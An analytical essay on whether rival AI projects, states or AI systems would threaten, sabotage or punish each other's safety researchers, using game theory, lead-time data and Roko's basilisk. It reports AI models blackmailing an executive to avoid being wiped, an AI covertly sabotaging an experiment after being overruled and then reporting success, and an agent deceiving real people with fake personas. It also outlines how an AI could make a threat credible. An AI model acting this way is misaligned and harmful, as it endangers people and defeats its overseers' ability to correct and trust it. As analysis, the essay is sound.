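# Rival AI projects and mutual threats: whether competitors would deter, sabotage or punish each other's safety work

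## The scenario and the concepts it needs

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Researchers who study this competition mostly worry that each side will hurry because the other does, and skimp on precautions. But one side could also act directly against the other by threatening its staff or computers, either to stop it from finishing first or, for very different reasons, to stop it from making its system safe.

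Suppose Project A expects to finish its system on 1 June and Project B expects to finish three weeks later. Each has a few hundred researchers and a data centre that a skilled intruder could disable for months. Each divides its effort between capability work, which makes the system more powerful or finishes it sooner, and safety work, which raises the chance that the system stays under its developers' control but usually delays it. If A finishes first and keeps control of its system, it gains the winner's advantage, which is the market or military edge that B wanted. If either system escapes control, it causes a shared catastrophe, which harms both projects and everyone else. B is now considering whether to threaten A and what to demand.

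### States, developers and AI systems

"B" in that last sentence could be a government, a company or the AI itself, and the answer changes with each.

States have the most ways to interfere with an AI project. They can bomb a data centre, hack into it or arrest the people who work there. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, treats the race mainly as one between the United States and China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries hold back AI progress by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, much as the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recommends.

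A developer is more constrained. A company that wrecked a rival's computers would face prosecution, and some of its employees would probably refuse to help or would go to the press. Companies usually compete through prices, hiring, lawsuits and lobbying.

An AI system that acts for itself may not share its developers' interests. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first system that plans strategically and seeks power to attack potential competitors as soon as it can. A stranger idea is that a future AI might punish the researchers who failed to help build it.

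Arguments about AI rivalry often mix all three actors, giving a company the motives of a state and the means of a superhuman machine. For a threat to be plausible, the same actor must have both the motive and the means to carry it out.

### Threat, blackmail, deterrence, sabotage, punishment

A threat is a declared or understood intention to harm someone if they do, or fail to do, a particular thing. For example, project B might threaten to disable project A's data centre if A starts its final training run. B's purpose is deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. If A values the run at 10 and the data centre at 40, the threat deters A if A thinks the chance of an attack is above one in four.

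Blackmail is a threat made to extract something, where the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do the harm. B would be blackmailing A if it threatened to publish the home addresses of A's researchers unless A handed over its model, because B gains nothing from the publication itself. B's threat against the data centre is not blackmail, because disabling it would remove a competitor, which B wants anyway.

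Sabotage means damaging the rival's project directly, and it needs no threat. B could corrupt A's training run and never mention it. Punishment is a response to something A has already done, as when A finishes its run and B disables the data centre because of it. The same damage may therefore be sabotage, punishment or both, depending on why B caused it.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that a state that might be attacked can harden or hide its AI facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by letting rivals see its work and sharing technology. The threat to retaliate is the least reliable of these against a covert attack, because the victim may not know who attacked.

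### Credible threats and two dilemmas

Whether A should believe B's threat depends on what B would do once A had ignored it. Let *g* be what B would gain by carrying out the threat at that moment, and *c* what B would lose through retaliation, prosecution or damaged trust. The threat is credible by itself if *g* is larger than *c*. While A's run is under way, disabling the data centre might win B the race, so *g* is large. Once A has finished and copied its model elsewhere, *g* drops towards zero and *c* does not change.

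B can strengthen a weak threat through commitment, which means binding itself in advance to an action it might otherwise not take. For example, it might stake money or reputation that it loses if it backs down. With a stake of *k*, B has reason to carry out the threat whenever *k* is larger than *c* − *g*. Blackmail always needs some such commitment if *c* is above zero, because its *g* is zero by definition.

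When both sides choose, game theorists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each side, where neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. Here, "restrain" means taking the time that safety work needs, and "race" means skipping it. The tables below list A's payoff first, and the numbers are only illustrative. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
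|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

If the reward for racing alone falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because each project's managers come to believe that a rushed system would probably escape control, the result is a trust dilemma.

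| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both equilibria. Which one the projects reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so A restrains only if *p* is above one half.

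If each project credibly threatens to take 3 from the payoff of a rival that races alone, the prisoner's dilemma becomes exactly the trust dilemma above. A threat against safety work encourages racing instead. Suppose that in the trust dilemma, B threatens to take 2 from A's payoff if A restrains. A then does better by racing whatever B does, so B does best to race too, and gets 1 when it could have had 3. With these payoffs the threat hurts B, so B would need some reward not included in the table to make it worthwhile.

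The most important facts about any threat are therefore who makes it and which kind of work they want to stop. A state that runs or protects a project belongs in the developer's row.

| Who threatens | To stop the other side's capability work | To stop the other side's safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | B threatens A's data centre unless A halts its final run. B fears coming second, or fears that A will lose control. | B threatens A's safety team. B needs a special reason, since this work usually slows A down and lowers a risk that B shares. |
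| AI system | B's AI threatens A's engineers, to prevent the birth of a system that could oppose it. | B's AI threatens A's safety researchers, perhaps because their methods would also work on it. |

The two rows differ most in the right-hand column. B's developers would suffer from a loss of control like everyone else. An AI that had already escaped its developers' control might have nothing to fear from a second AI doing the same, or it might fear the second AI as a competitor. Its attitude to A's safety work would depend on which was true.

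### How close the leading projects are

This scenario assumes that rivals reach similar capabilities at about the same time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has worked out which public model led on each day since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the 17, at 98 days.

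The count that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on 8 July overstates how often the lead passed between companies, because it includes times when a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI held the lead for at least 194 days without a break. Some of the changes are also too small to trust. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, each with a margin of error several points wide.

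The lead was still changing hands in the autumn, on a different index. According to Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first at the end of October with 60 points, and Anthropic passed it with Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the new model at 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57.

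Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are further behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This lag averaged four months, up from three in an earlier study that ran to October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average gap in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, which makes 8 points a little over six months of progress, so six months looks more accurate than four.

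Later estimates of the gap vary with the measure used. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days before Kimi's release on 4 November. By 3 December, because no better open model had come out, the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which matters here because a project would carry out many of its threats by breaking into computers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter export controls and defences against copying could lengthen the Chinese lag to nine months, though this is a trade-press estimate.

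So a gap of a few weeks is realistic for the top American companies, which are subject to the same courts and police. The United States and China, the pair most able to attack each other's projects, seem to be several months apart. Even that is uncertain, because these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that developers may hold back stronger ones, so B could be three months behind while believing the gap is three weeks. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks such ignorance about rivals is the main danger of the period before advanced AI arrives, and would shorten that period with a faster and more open race. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the main danger is the speed, because it rewards cutting corners.

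### What a lead of three weeks is worth

A three-week lead would hardly matter in most industries, but it could matter enormously if A's finished system does AI research. Suppose the system makes A's research *s* times faster, and B has to wait three weeks for a system as good. In that time A does 3*s* weeks' worth of ordinary research, which is thirty weeks' worth if *s* is 10 and nearly three years' worth if *s* is 50. With a large speedup, a three-week delay therefore leaves B far behind in ability. This estimate is crude, and A would gain less if chips were scarce or some experiments took a fixed time.

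A larger gap in ability endangers B only if A's system can use it before B's system has a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple test with three quantities: *L*, the second system's lag; *a*, the time the first needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower the second; and *d*, the time the second needs to prepare a defence. They assume that both systems take equally long to mature, so that period cancels out. If *a* < *L* + *d*, only one system survives. In one of their examples, the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, in any unit of time, and a single survivor is almost certain. If the lag instead averages 15 and the attack time 30, with the same defence time, the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3 per cent.

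The speed of research can be added to their test. If research *s* times faster divides both the attack time *a* and the defence time *d* by *s*, the condition becomes *a* − *d* < *sL*, where *L* is the lead. Suppose an attack would need 200 days at ordinary speed, a defence would need 50, and the lead is 21 days. At ordinary speed both systems survive, because the difference of 150 days is more than 21. At eight times that speed, with the same 21-day lead, only one survives, because 8 × 21 is 168, which is more than 150.

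Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting one survivor, partly because attackers seem to have the edge in cyber conflict when both sides invest little. If each side finds a single flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both found the same one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives a reason to doubt that one state would eliminate its rivals. He argues that even very advanced AI would not allow a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, cut its systems off from networks and keep several ways of delivering its weapons, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike. A nuclear arsenal is a defence that exists before the race starts, so the lag does not leave a state exposed in the way it could a company, which has no equivalent defence. A government that wrongly believed its rival was close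 to being capable of such a strike might still attack first.

If one system survives, almost everything depends on whether people control it, and threats between projects matter only in the short time before it wins. If several survive, they can go on threatening each other indefinitely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humanity would be safer with several. In their example, each system has a one in ten chance of sharing human values. With a lone survivor, people would depend on that one chance, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on their side, and people could form alliances with some of the others. The two authors concede that long wars between the systems could kill human bystanders.

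The argument from large numbers is weak for a race between two projects. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values and the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. If A and B train their systems by the same methods and make the same mistakes, that chance could be as low as 10 per cent, the same as for a single system.

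## When a threat against researchers is credible

An AI project depends on a few hundred researchers, and frightening a person takes less skill than disabling a data centre. Someone who wanted to slow a rival down, or to keep its system unsafe, might therefore threaten the people who do the work. The argument that an AI or its backers could control researchers in this way has four premises:

1. The AI or its backers are willing to threaten researchers.
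2. They can work out which researchers matter, and can reach them.
3. They will carry out the threat against anyone who defies it.
4. The researchers will give way.

If each of the four premises is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the threat has only about a 24 per cent chance of working. The last two premises also depend on each other. Researchers have little reason to give in if they doubt that the harm will come, and if they all give in, the threatener never has to show that it was serious.

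Suppose a safety researcher at Project A receives such a threat. Let *q* be her estimate of the chance that she suffers the harm if she refuses, and *q*₀ her estimate if she complies. Let *H* be how bad the harm would be, and *C* how bad complying would be for her, including any damage to other people she cares about. She complies if (*q* − *q*₀)*H* is larger than *C*. The threat fails if she thinks it is empty, because *q* is then low. It also fails if she expects the threatener to hurt her anyway or to return later with a new demand, because complying then does little to protect her.

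### Whether an AI would make the threat

In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published tests of 16 language models from several companies in simulated offices. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, describes the best-known test. Researchers put each model in charge of a fictional company's e-mail. In some versions they also gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The model could learn from the e-mails that Kyle, an executive, planned to wipe and replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The lowest rate among five leading models from five companies was 79 per cent.

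Two other tests involved no blackmail. In one, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. On average, the models cancelled it about 60 per cent of the time. In the other, a competitor asked for the company's confidential plans after the company had turned against the model's goal. All 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent. When the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, they behaved well, except that one model leaked the plans in one of its hundred runs.

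The set-up was artificial. In some versions, e-mails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, so the model had to choose between accepting the wipe and harming someone. Salib concedes that without those e-mails many models would have tried persuasion first. Critics of earlier experiments had objected that the instructions pushed models to act as villains, for example by telling them that only the goal mattered. Anthropic's instructions did not do that, and models still blackmailed at high rates even when they had no stated goal and the replacement shared their aims. The models may also have suspected a test, but this probably lowered the rates, because when Anthropic prompted them to consider the possibility, they blackmailed less in the runs where they suspected a fake.

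According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same test. In a longer technical account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier behaviour to a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools to act by itself. Faced with Kyle, the model seems to have treated the e-mails as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

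Training on examples of good behaviour alone did not help much. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI turning down similar temptations, the model's rate of misconduct, averaged over blackmail and two other tests, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misconduct at least as much.

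The score of zero is stronger evidence for some models than for others. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Later models may also have been trained on text about the Kyle scenario, since the original research has been public since 2025. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover. The score also applies only to Claude models. Whether a model will blackmail depends on how its developer trains it, so a project that skimps on safety work to win a race is more likely to produce one that will.

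In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. One of their scenarios resembles the case of an AI that objects to safety research. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in a fictional AI laboratory, had twice protested against an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of its own states, and the project's leader had overruled it. It made no threat, but in 11 of 20 runs it secretly altered the work. In one run it replaced a file with zeros so that the training had no effect, then reported success. It had reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would notice and restart it. Because Lynch and colleagues had searched for a scenario that would provoke this behavior, the rate is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Only one of the eleven other models tested in this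 scenario did anything covert, and it did so in a single run.

An AI that makes a threat exposes itself, and developers can switch it off if they still control it. An AI that its developers still control would usually do better to sabotage the work quietly, as Gemini did. Blackmail was attractive in the 2025 test because the AI had few other ways to stop the wipe.

The human backers of an AI could also make the threat themselves and use the AI as an assistant. Its own motives would then hardly matter, as long as it went along with them. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from his investors a payment to himself, and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

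In July 2026 an AI agent put pressure on real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI was testing whether AI agents, systems that work through long tasks by themselves, could extract protected data from a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several made-up identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No one had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs AISI had misconfigured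 the task so that it looked impossible by permitted means, but agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

The agent tricked and pestered people but did not threaten them. The incident is still relevant to willingness, because the agent accepted harm to strangers to finish a task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the original run from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 83 per cent of the replays and three other models in between 0 and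 13 per cent. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers.

So some AIs will harm people when harm looks like the way to achieve a goal. In most of this evidence, the victim was in the way of the AI's task or its survival. A researcher making another company's AI safe isn't in the way of either. An AI would threaten her only if it saw that other AI as a future competitor, or if its backers told it to.

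### Finding and reaching the right people

In the 2025 tests the researchers gave the model both its victim and his secret, but the agent in the AISI incident had to find its own target. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the developer's e-mail address used a domain the agent had already seen in the records of its test environment, so it wrongly inferred that infecting his software would give it control of a computer in the test. The agent contacted him easily, and within four days it had opened accounts, joined a public discussion of his code and sent e-mails, some with malicious downloads, to him and another developer.

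Finding AI safety researchers would be easier, because they publish under their own names. It is harder to know which of them a project could not do without, and the answer depends on what the threatener wants. It may need to frighten only one person with the right password to steal a model, but it would have to frighten most of the team to stop a project's safety work.

Suppose 20 people do the safety work and each has a 0.7 chance of giving way, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 give way is less than one in a thousand. If each also has a one in ten chance of reporting the threat, the chance that the project receives at least one report is 88 per cent. The project could then warn the rest of the team, look for the source, and shut down its own AI if that is the source. A threat to a whole team is therefore very hard to keep secret, although researchers who talk to each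 other would not decide independently, so the real numbers could be better or worse for whoever makes the threat.

A threat's credibility also depends on the kind of harm threatened. An AI with an internet connection can publish secrets, forge evidence or break into a researcher's accounts. To injure her, it would need a machine near her that it could control, or a person willing to do it. Human backers would mainly add this ability to cause physical harm.

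### Carrying out a threat that has failed

If Kyle ignores the e-mail, the wipe goes ahead and the AI that threatened him is gone. Exposing his affair afterwards would not bring the AI back. He has reason to worry only if the AI has already arranged for the message to go out, and he can't easily check whether it has.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If the threatener would lose more by carrying out a threat (*c*) than it would gain (*g*), a target who knows this will ignore the threat. Besides staking its reputation, Schelling argued, the threatener can hand the decision to someone else or to a device it cannot stop. It can also break one large threat into a series of small ones, so that it loses little by carrying out the first and makes the rest believable. These methods work only if the target learns of the commitment before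 deciding.

Some of these remedies are easy to implement in software. For example, an AI can schedule a message and then delete its own ability to cancel it. Proving this to the target is much harder, because an AI that was bluffing would send her the same warning.

For some harms the problem hardly arises, because *c* is close to zero. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that published a personal attack on a human maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, to make him reverse his rejection of its proposed change. A human contributor who did this would risk his reputation, but an agent that can open a new account risks very little. An AI could therefore most credibly threaten small harms that carry little risk for itself.

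A threatener with many targets has a further reason to follow through. Suppose punishing one researcher who refused raises by *x* the probability that each of *n* others gives way, and each one who gives way is worth *v* to the threatener. Punishment is then worthwhile if *nxv* is larger than *c* − *g*. If *c* is 10, *g* is zero, *x* is 0.2 and *v* is 2, it is worthwhile with 30 others (12 against 10) but not with 20 (8 against 10). This works only if the others learn that the victim was punished for refusing a demand. That publicity makes the threat more credible but also helps the police.

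### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a user of the web forum LessWrong called Roko argued that a threat could work even without an audience, and even if the threatener came into existence only after its targets had made their choice. According to LessWrong's account, he imagined a future superintelligent AI that did what humanity would want on careful reflection. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because it could do so much good. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. Its main targets would be people who had thought about this argument, since they would be best able to predict what it would do. Others called the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put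 a person in danger. Roko meant it as a reason not to build an AI of that kind.

According to causal decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not. Punishing them would use up resources without changing the past, and there would be no later targets to influence. An AI that follows this theory will therefore not punish, and anyone who understands the AI can predict that.

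Some decision theorists reject causal decision theory for reasons unrelated to Roko. If A plays the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section against an exact copy of itself, the two will choose alike, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. Under causal decision theory, A should still race, because its choice does not cause the copy's choice and racing gives A a better result whatever the copy does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, proposed timeless decision theory as an alternative, and the cryptographer Wei Dai developed a related one, updateless decision theory. Both treat the two choices as results of the same reasoning, so A in effect chooses for both and should show restraint.

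The same reasoning can connect agents who live at different times. LessWrong gives the example of Alice, who knows the exact program of Bob, an agent who will exist later. Bob will make things unpleasant for Alice unless she leaves him money. Alice predicts Bob by, in effect, running his program in her head, so her prediction matches whatever he will decide. If Bob were going to be lenient, Alice would have foreseen it and kept her money. If Bob follows timeless or updateless decision theory, he can therefore have a reason to punish her, even though nothing he does can affect the past.

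Suppose a future AI has a policy of punishing people who refuse to help it. Let *V* be the value to the AI of one person's help, *c* the value it loses by punishing one person, *a* the chance that someone helps without any threat, and *d* the increase in that chance due to the policy. The AI has to punish those who still refuse, so the policy benefits it if *dV* is larger than (1 − *a* − *d*)*c*. With *V* at 100, *c* at 5, *a* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.2, the AI gains 20 and loses 3.5. If *d* is zero, it gains nothing and loses 4.5.

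Yudkowsky's replies, one in 2010 and others on Reddit in 2014, all give reasons to think that *d* is zero. The AI would most like people to believe the threat and to avoid spending resources on carrying it out. If people give money out of fear, the AI benefits whether or not it later punishes those who refused, so the fear alone gives it no reason to follow through. Its actual policy matters only if people can tell an AI that will punish from one that is bluffing.

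To do that, researchers would need to know the AI's program as Alice knows Bob's, and no one knows the program of an AI that does not exist. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to arrange it.

He also recommended a policy of accepting trades that benefit both sides and ignoring blackmail. If Alice will refuse no matter what Bob does, and Bob takes that into account, he gains nothing by punishing her.

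A defender of Roko can answer that the AI might commit to punishing before it learns Alice's policy. But Alice might also commit to refusing before she works out what the AI would do, and the abstract problem does not determine whose commitment counts as earlier. This would be a real difficulty between two superintelligent agents that could read each other's programs. Roko's argument still fails for humans, because they cannot read the AI's program. Yudkowsky's point about knowledge is therefore his most secure reply, since it holds whichever decision theory is correct.

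The same objections apply if the imagined punisher is a rival project's AI taking revenge on people who made its competitor safe. The researcher would also have to guess which of many possible AIs will exist, and those AIs could make opposite demands.

Most LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped to spread the belief that the site's members took it seriously. He later said that he had never thought Roko was right, and had objected to someone publishing an idea that he believed would harm its readers. Roko reported that one person at the institute where Yudkowsky worked had terrible nightmares about it. If that is true, the idea frightened someone even though the AI did not exist and nobody had made a threat, but it did not give any AI a reason to act.

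### Whether researchers would give way

In the AISI incident, two people resisted pressure. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had come across the malicious code by chance, posted a public warning. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that two accounts, both run by the agent, replied with detailed explanations of why he was wrong. Demir thought they were human. SC Media adds that he began to doubt himself, then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request on security grounds. AISI warns that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them.

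Demir could expose a lie by checking the code, but a researcher who receives a threat has no comparable way to check whether someone will carry it out. Demir and the maintainer also faced no harm for refusing. The incident is therefore better evidence of how people resist manipulation than of whether they would give in to fear.

A researcher who decides each case on its merits will comply whenever (*q* − *q*₀)*H* is larger than *C*, and a threatener who knows this can choose threats that are just large enough. A researcher who always refuses will sometimes suffer harm that she could have avoided, but she should receive fewer threats. Let *t* be the number of threats she would receive a year if she decided case by case, and *u* the number if she always refused. Assume for simplicity that compliance ends each threat, so that *q*₀ is zero. Always refusing is then better if *u*/*t* is smaller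 than *C*/(*qH*). If *C* is 20, *H* is 100 and *q* is one half, she loses 20 by complying with a threat and an average of 50 by refusing, so complying is better in any single case. Always refusing is still better over time if it cuts the number of threats by more than 60 per cent.

A researcher's promise to refuse has the same weakness as the threat against her. She may prefer not to keep it when the moment comes, and the threatener knows this. Her refusal is most credible when she has no choice. A project can require two people to approve any copying of its model, and can suspend the access of anyone who reports a threat until its security staff have dealt with it. A threat then can't make her hand over the model, however frightened she is. The project must also protect her and her family, because she bears the harm of refusing while the project gets most of the benefit of a reputation for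 it. Without that protection, she has good reason to comply and tell nobody.

These arrangements work less well when the threatener demands worse safety work, because no rule about access can prevent a frightened researcher from testing a system less thoroughly than she could. But this demand is also hard to enforce. The threatener can check whether a stolen password works far more easily than whether the researcher is doing a worse job, so she can promise to comply and carry on as before.

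*C* also depends on what she believes about her work. She may think that dropping it would add one chance in a thousand to the risk of a shared catastrophe, and that refusing the threat would give her a one in twenty chance of being killed. If so, her own safety gives her little reason to refuse. But if she cares about everyone else who would die in the catastrophe, that added risk could outweigh almost anything that could happen to her. Some people would refuse for that reason and many would not, especially if the threat were against their children.

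### Threats from states and companies

A government doesn't need timeless decision theory to threaten a researcher, because it already exists and she can see how it has treated others. If it arrests her, her colleagues will hear about it, so the arrest could immediately serve to deter them too. It may also have agents near her, or she may have relatives within its borders. In such cases, a government easily satisfies the premises that it can reach her and would carry out its threat, which are the weakest premises for an AI acting alone.

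Companies can make milder threats credibly. An employer can threaten to sue a researcher who takes secrets to a competitor, or to withhold her shares if her contract allows it. It has lawyers to carry this out, and other employees are watching. A company's threat of violence would be much less credible, because the prosecution that would follow makes *c* enormous.

A researcher's policy of refusing to give in helps against a state only when the threat is blackmail. If a government gains from the harm itself, because a rival project would lose someone it cannot replace, *g* may be larger than *c*, and her refusal does not reduce its motive. She then needs guards and her own government's protection. The states that have killed rival countries' weapons scientists did not need the scientists to give in, because killing them stopped their work.

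## When both sides make threats

If a researcher gives in to one side's threat, the other side may punish her for it. Suppose Projects A and B each announce that, if they win the race, they will harm everyone who worked for the loser, and everyone believes both threats. Let A win with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*, and let *h* be the harm to each researcher on the losing side. A researcher who works for A then expects to lose (1 − *p*)*h*, one who works for B expects to lose *ph*, and one who works for neither loses nothing. The table shows these expected losses when *h* is 100.

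| | Works for A | Works for B | Works for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| *p* = 0.7 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| *p* = 0.7, and both sides punish abstainers | 30 | 70 | 100 |

When the projects are evenly matched, the two threats give a researcher no reason to prefer A or B. They still give everyone a reason to leave the field, and a researcher will stay only if the work is worth more than 50 to her. When A is likelier to win, the threats also push people towards A, which can raise its chances and strengthen the push. The difference in expected harm between the two jobs is (2*p* − 1)*h*, so if the people who move to A raise its chances from 0.7 to 0.8, the difference grows from 40 to 60. A project that is behind therefore has little reason to threaten first if it expects the other to threaten back.

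If both sides also punish people who stay out, anyone who abstains suffers the full *h*, because whichever side wins will inflict it. Everyone then has to pick a side. Even at *p* = 0.5, joining either project reduces the expected harm from 100 to 50.

Threats against safety researchers alone would work differently, because these researchers can avoid the threat by moving to capability work at the same company, which is easier than leaving the field. If A and B made equal threats of this kind, they would remain as evenly matched as before, but both would do less safety work, which makes a shared catastrophe more likely.

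### Whether many threats cancel out

A common objection to Roko's argument is that the threats cancel out. One possible AI would punish people who failed to help build it, but another would punish people who did help, perhaps because it opposes the first. Because many possible AIs would make opposite demands, the objection goes, a researcher should ignore them all.

Defenders of the argument reply that the threats cancel out only if their expected harms are equal. Suppose the AI that punishes refusal has a 1 per cent chance of existing, the AI that punishes help has a 0.6 per cent chance, and either punishment would do 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is then 100 units for refusing and 60 for helping, so helping is still better by 40. Defenders also argue that the best-known version of the threat is the most likely, because so many people have thought about it.

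The arithmetic is right, and it answers the objection when the threateners are real. A researcher threatened by two governments knows what each demands and can roughly judge which is more able to hurt her. If the threats came from the top American companies, which have traded the lead every few weeks, her estimate of *p* might well be close to one half, but equal threats would still push her out of the field.

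The objection still holds for imagined AIs, but for different reasons. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so nobody knows whether the 1 per cent or the 0.6 per cent should be the larger number. An imagined AI's fame does not show that it is more likely to exist, because that depends on what developers train, and forum discussions have little to do with that. Someone who acted on the slightest difference in probability because the harm was so large would have to obey whoever described the largest harm.

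### Hostages, Chicken and commitment races

The projects can also use their threats on each other. If A can harm B's people and B can harm A's, each side in effect holds the other's staff hostage. Suppose A would gain 20 points from attacking B's team but lose 60 if B took revenge. A holds back if it thinks the chance of revenge is above one in three. This only works if B can still strike after A's attack, and if A expects B to do so even though revenge would no longer gain B anything. If all of B's means of revenge run in one data centre that A can disable, A can attack without facing revenge.

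Mutual hostages may prevent an attack, but each side can still use its hostages to make demands. Suppose A and B each insist that the other delay its final training run, and threaten harm if it refuses. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The payoffs below for Chicken come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

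| Chicken | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A insists | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

A's best choice is to insist if B will yield and to yield if B will insist. The game has two equilibria in which one side yields, and each side prefers the one in which the other yields. A can settle the matter by making itself unable to yield, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If B sees this in time, B's best choice is to yield, and A gets a payoff of 5.

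B can make threats too. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will compete to commit first. Such an agent will bully anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already committed. Which side counts as first depends less on when each commits than on what each has learned about the other. An agent that spends a long time studying its rival risks discovering a commitment it must give in to, so it has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

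In the game above, suppose A thinks there is a chance *r* that B has already committed to insisting without A knowing. If A commits, its expected payoff is −9*r* + 5(1 − *r*). If A waits to find out, it can yield to a committed B and get 1. If B has not committed, assume the two settle on 3 each. A's expected payoff from waiting is then *r* + 3(1 − *r*), so committing is better if *r* is below one in six. If both sides put the chance at one in ten, both commit and both get −9.

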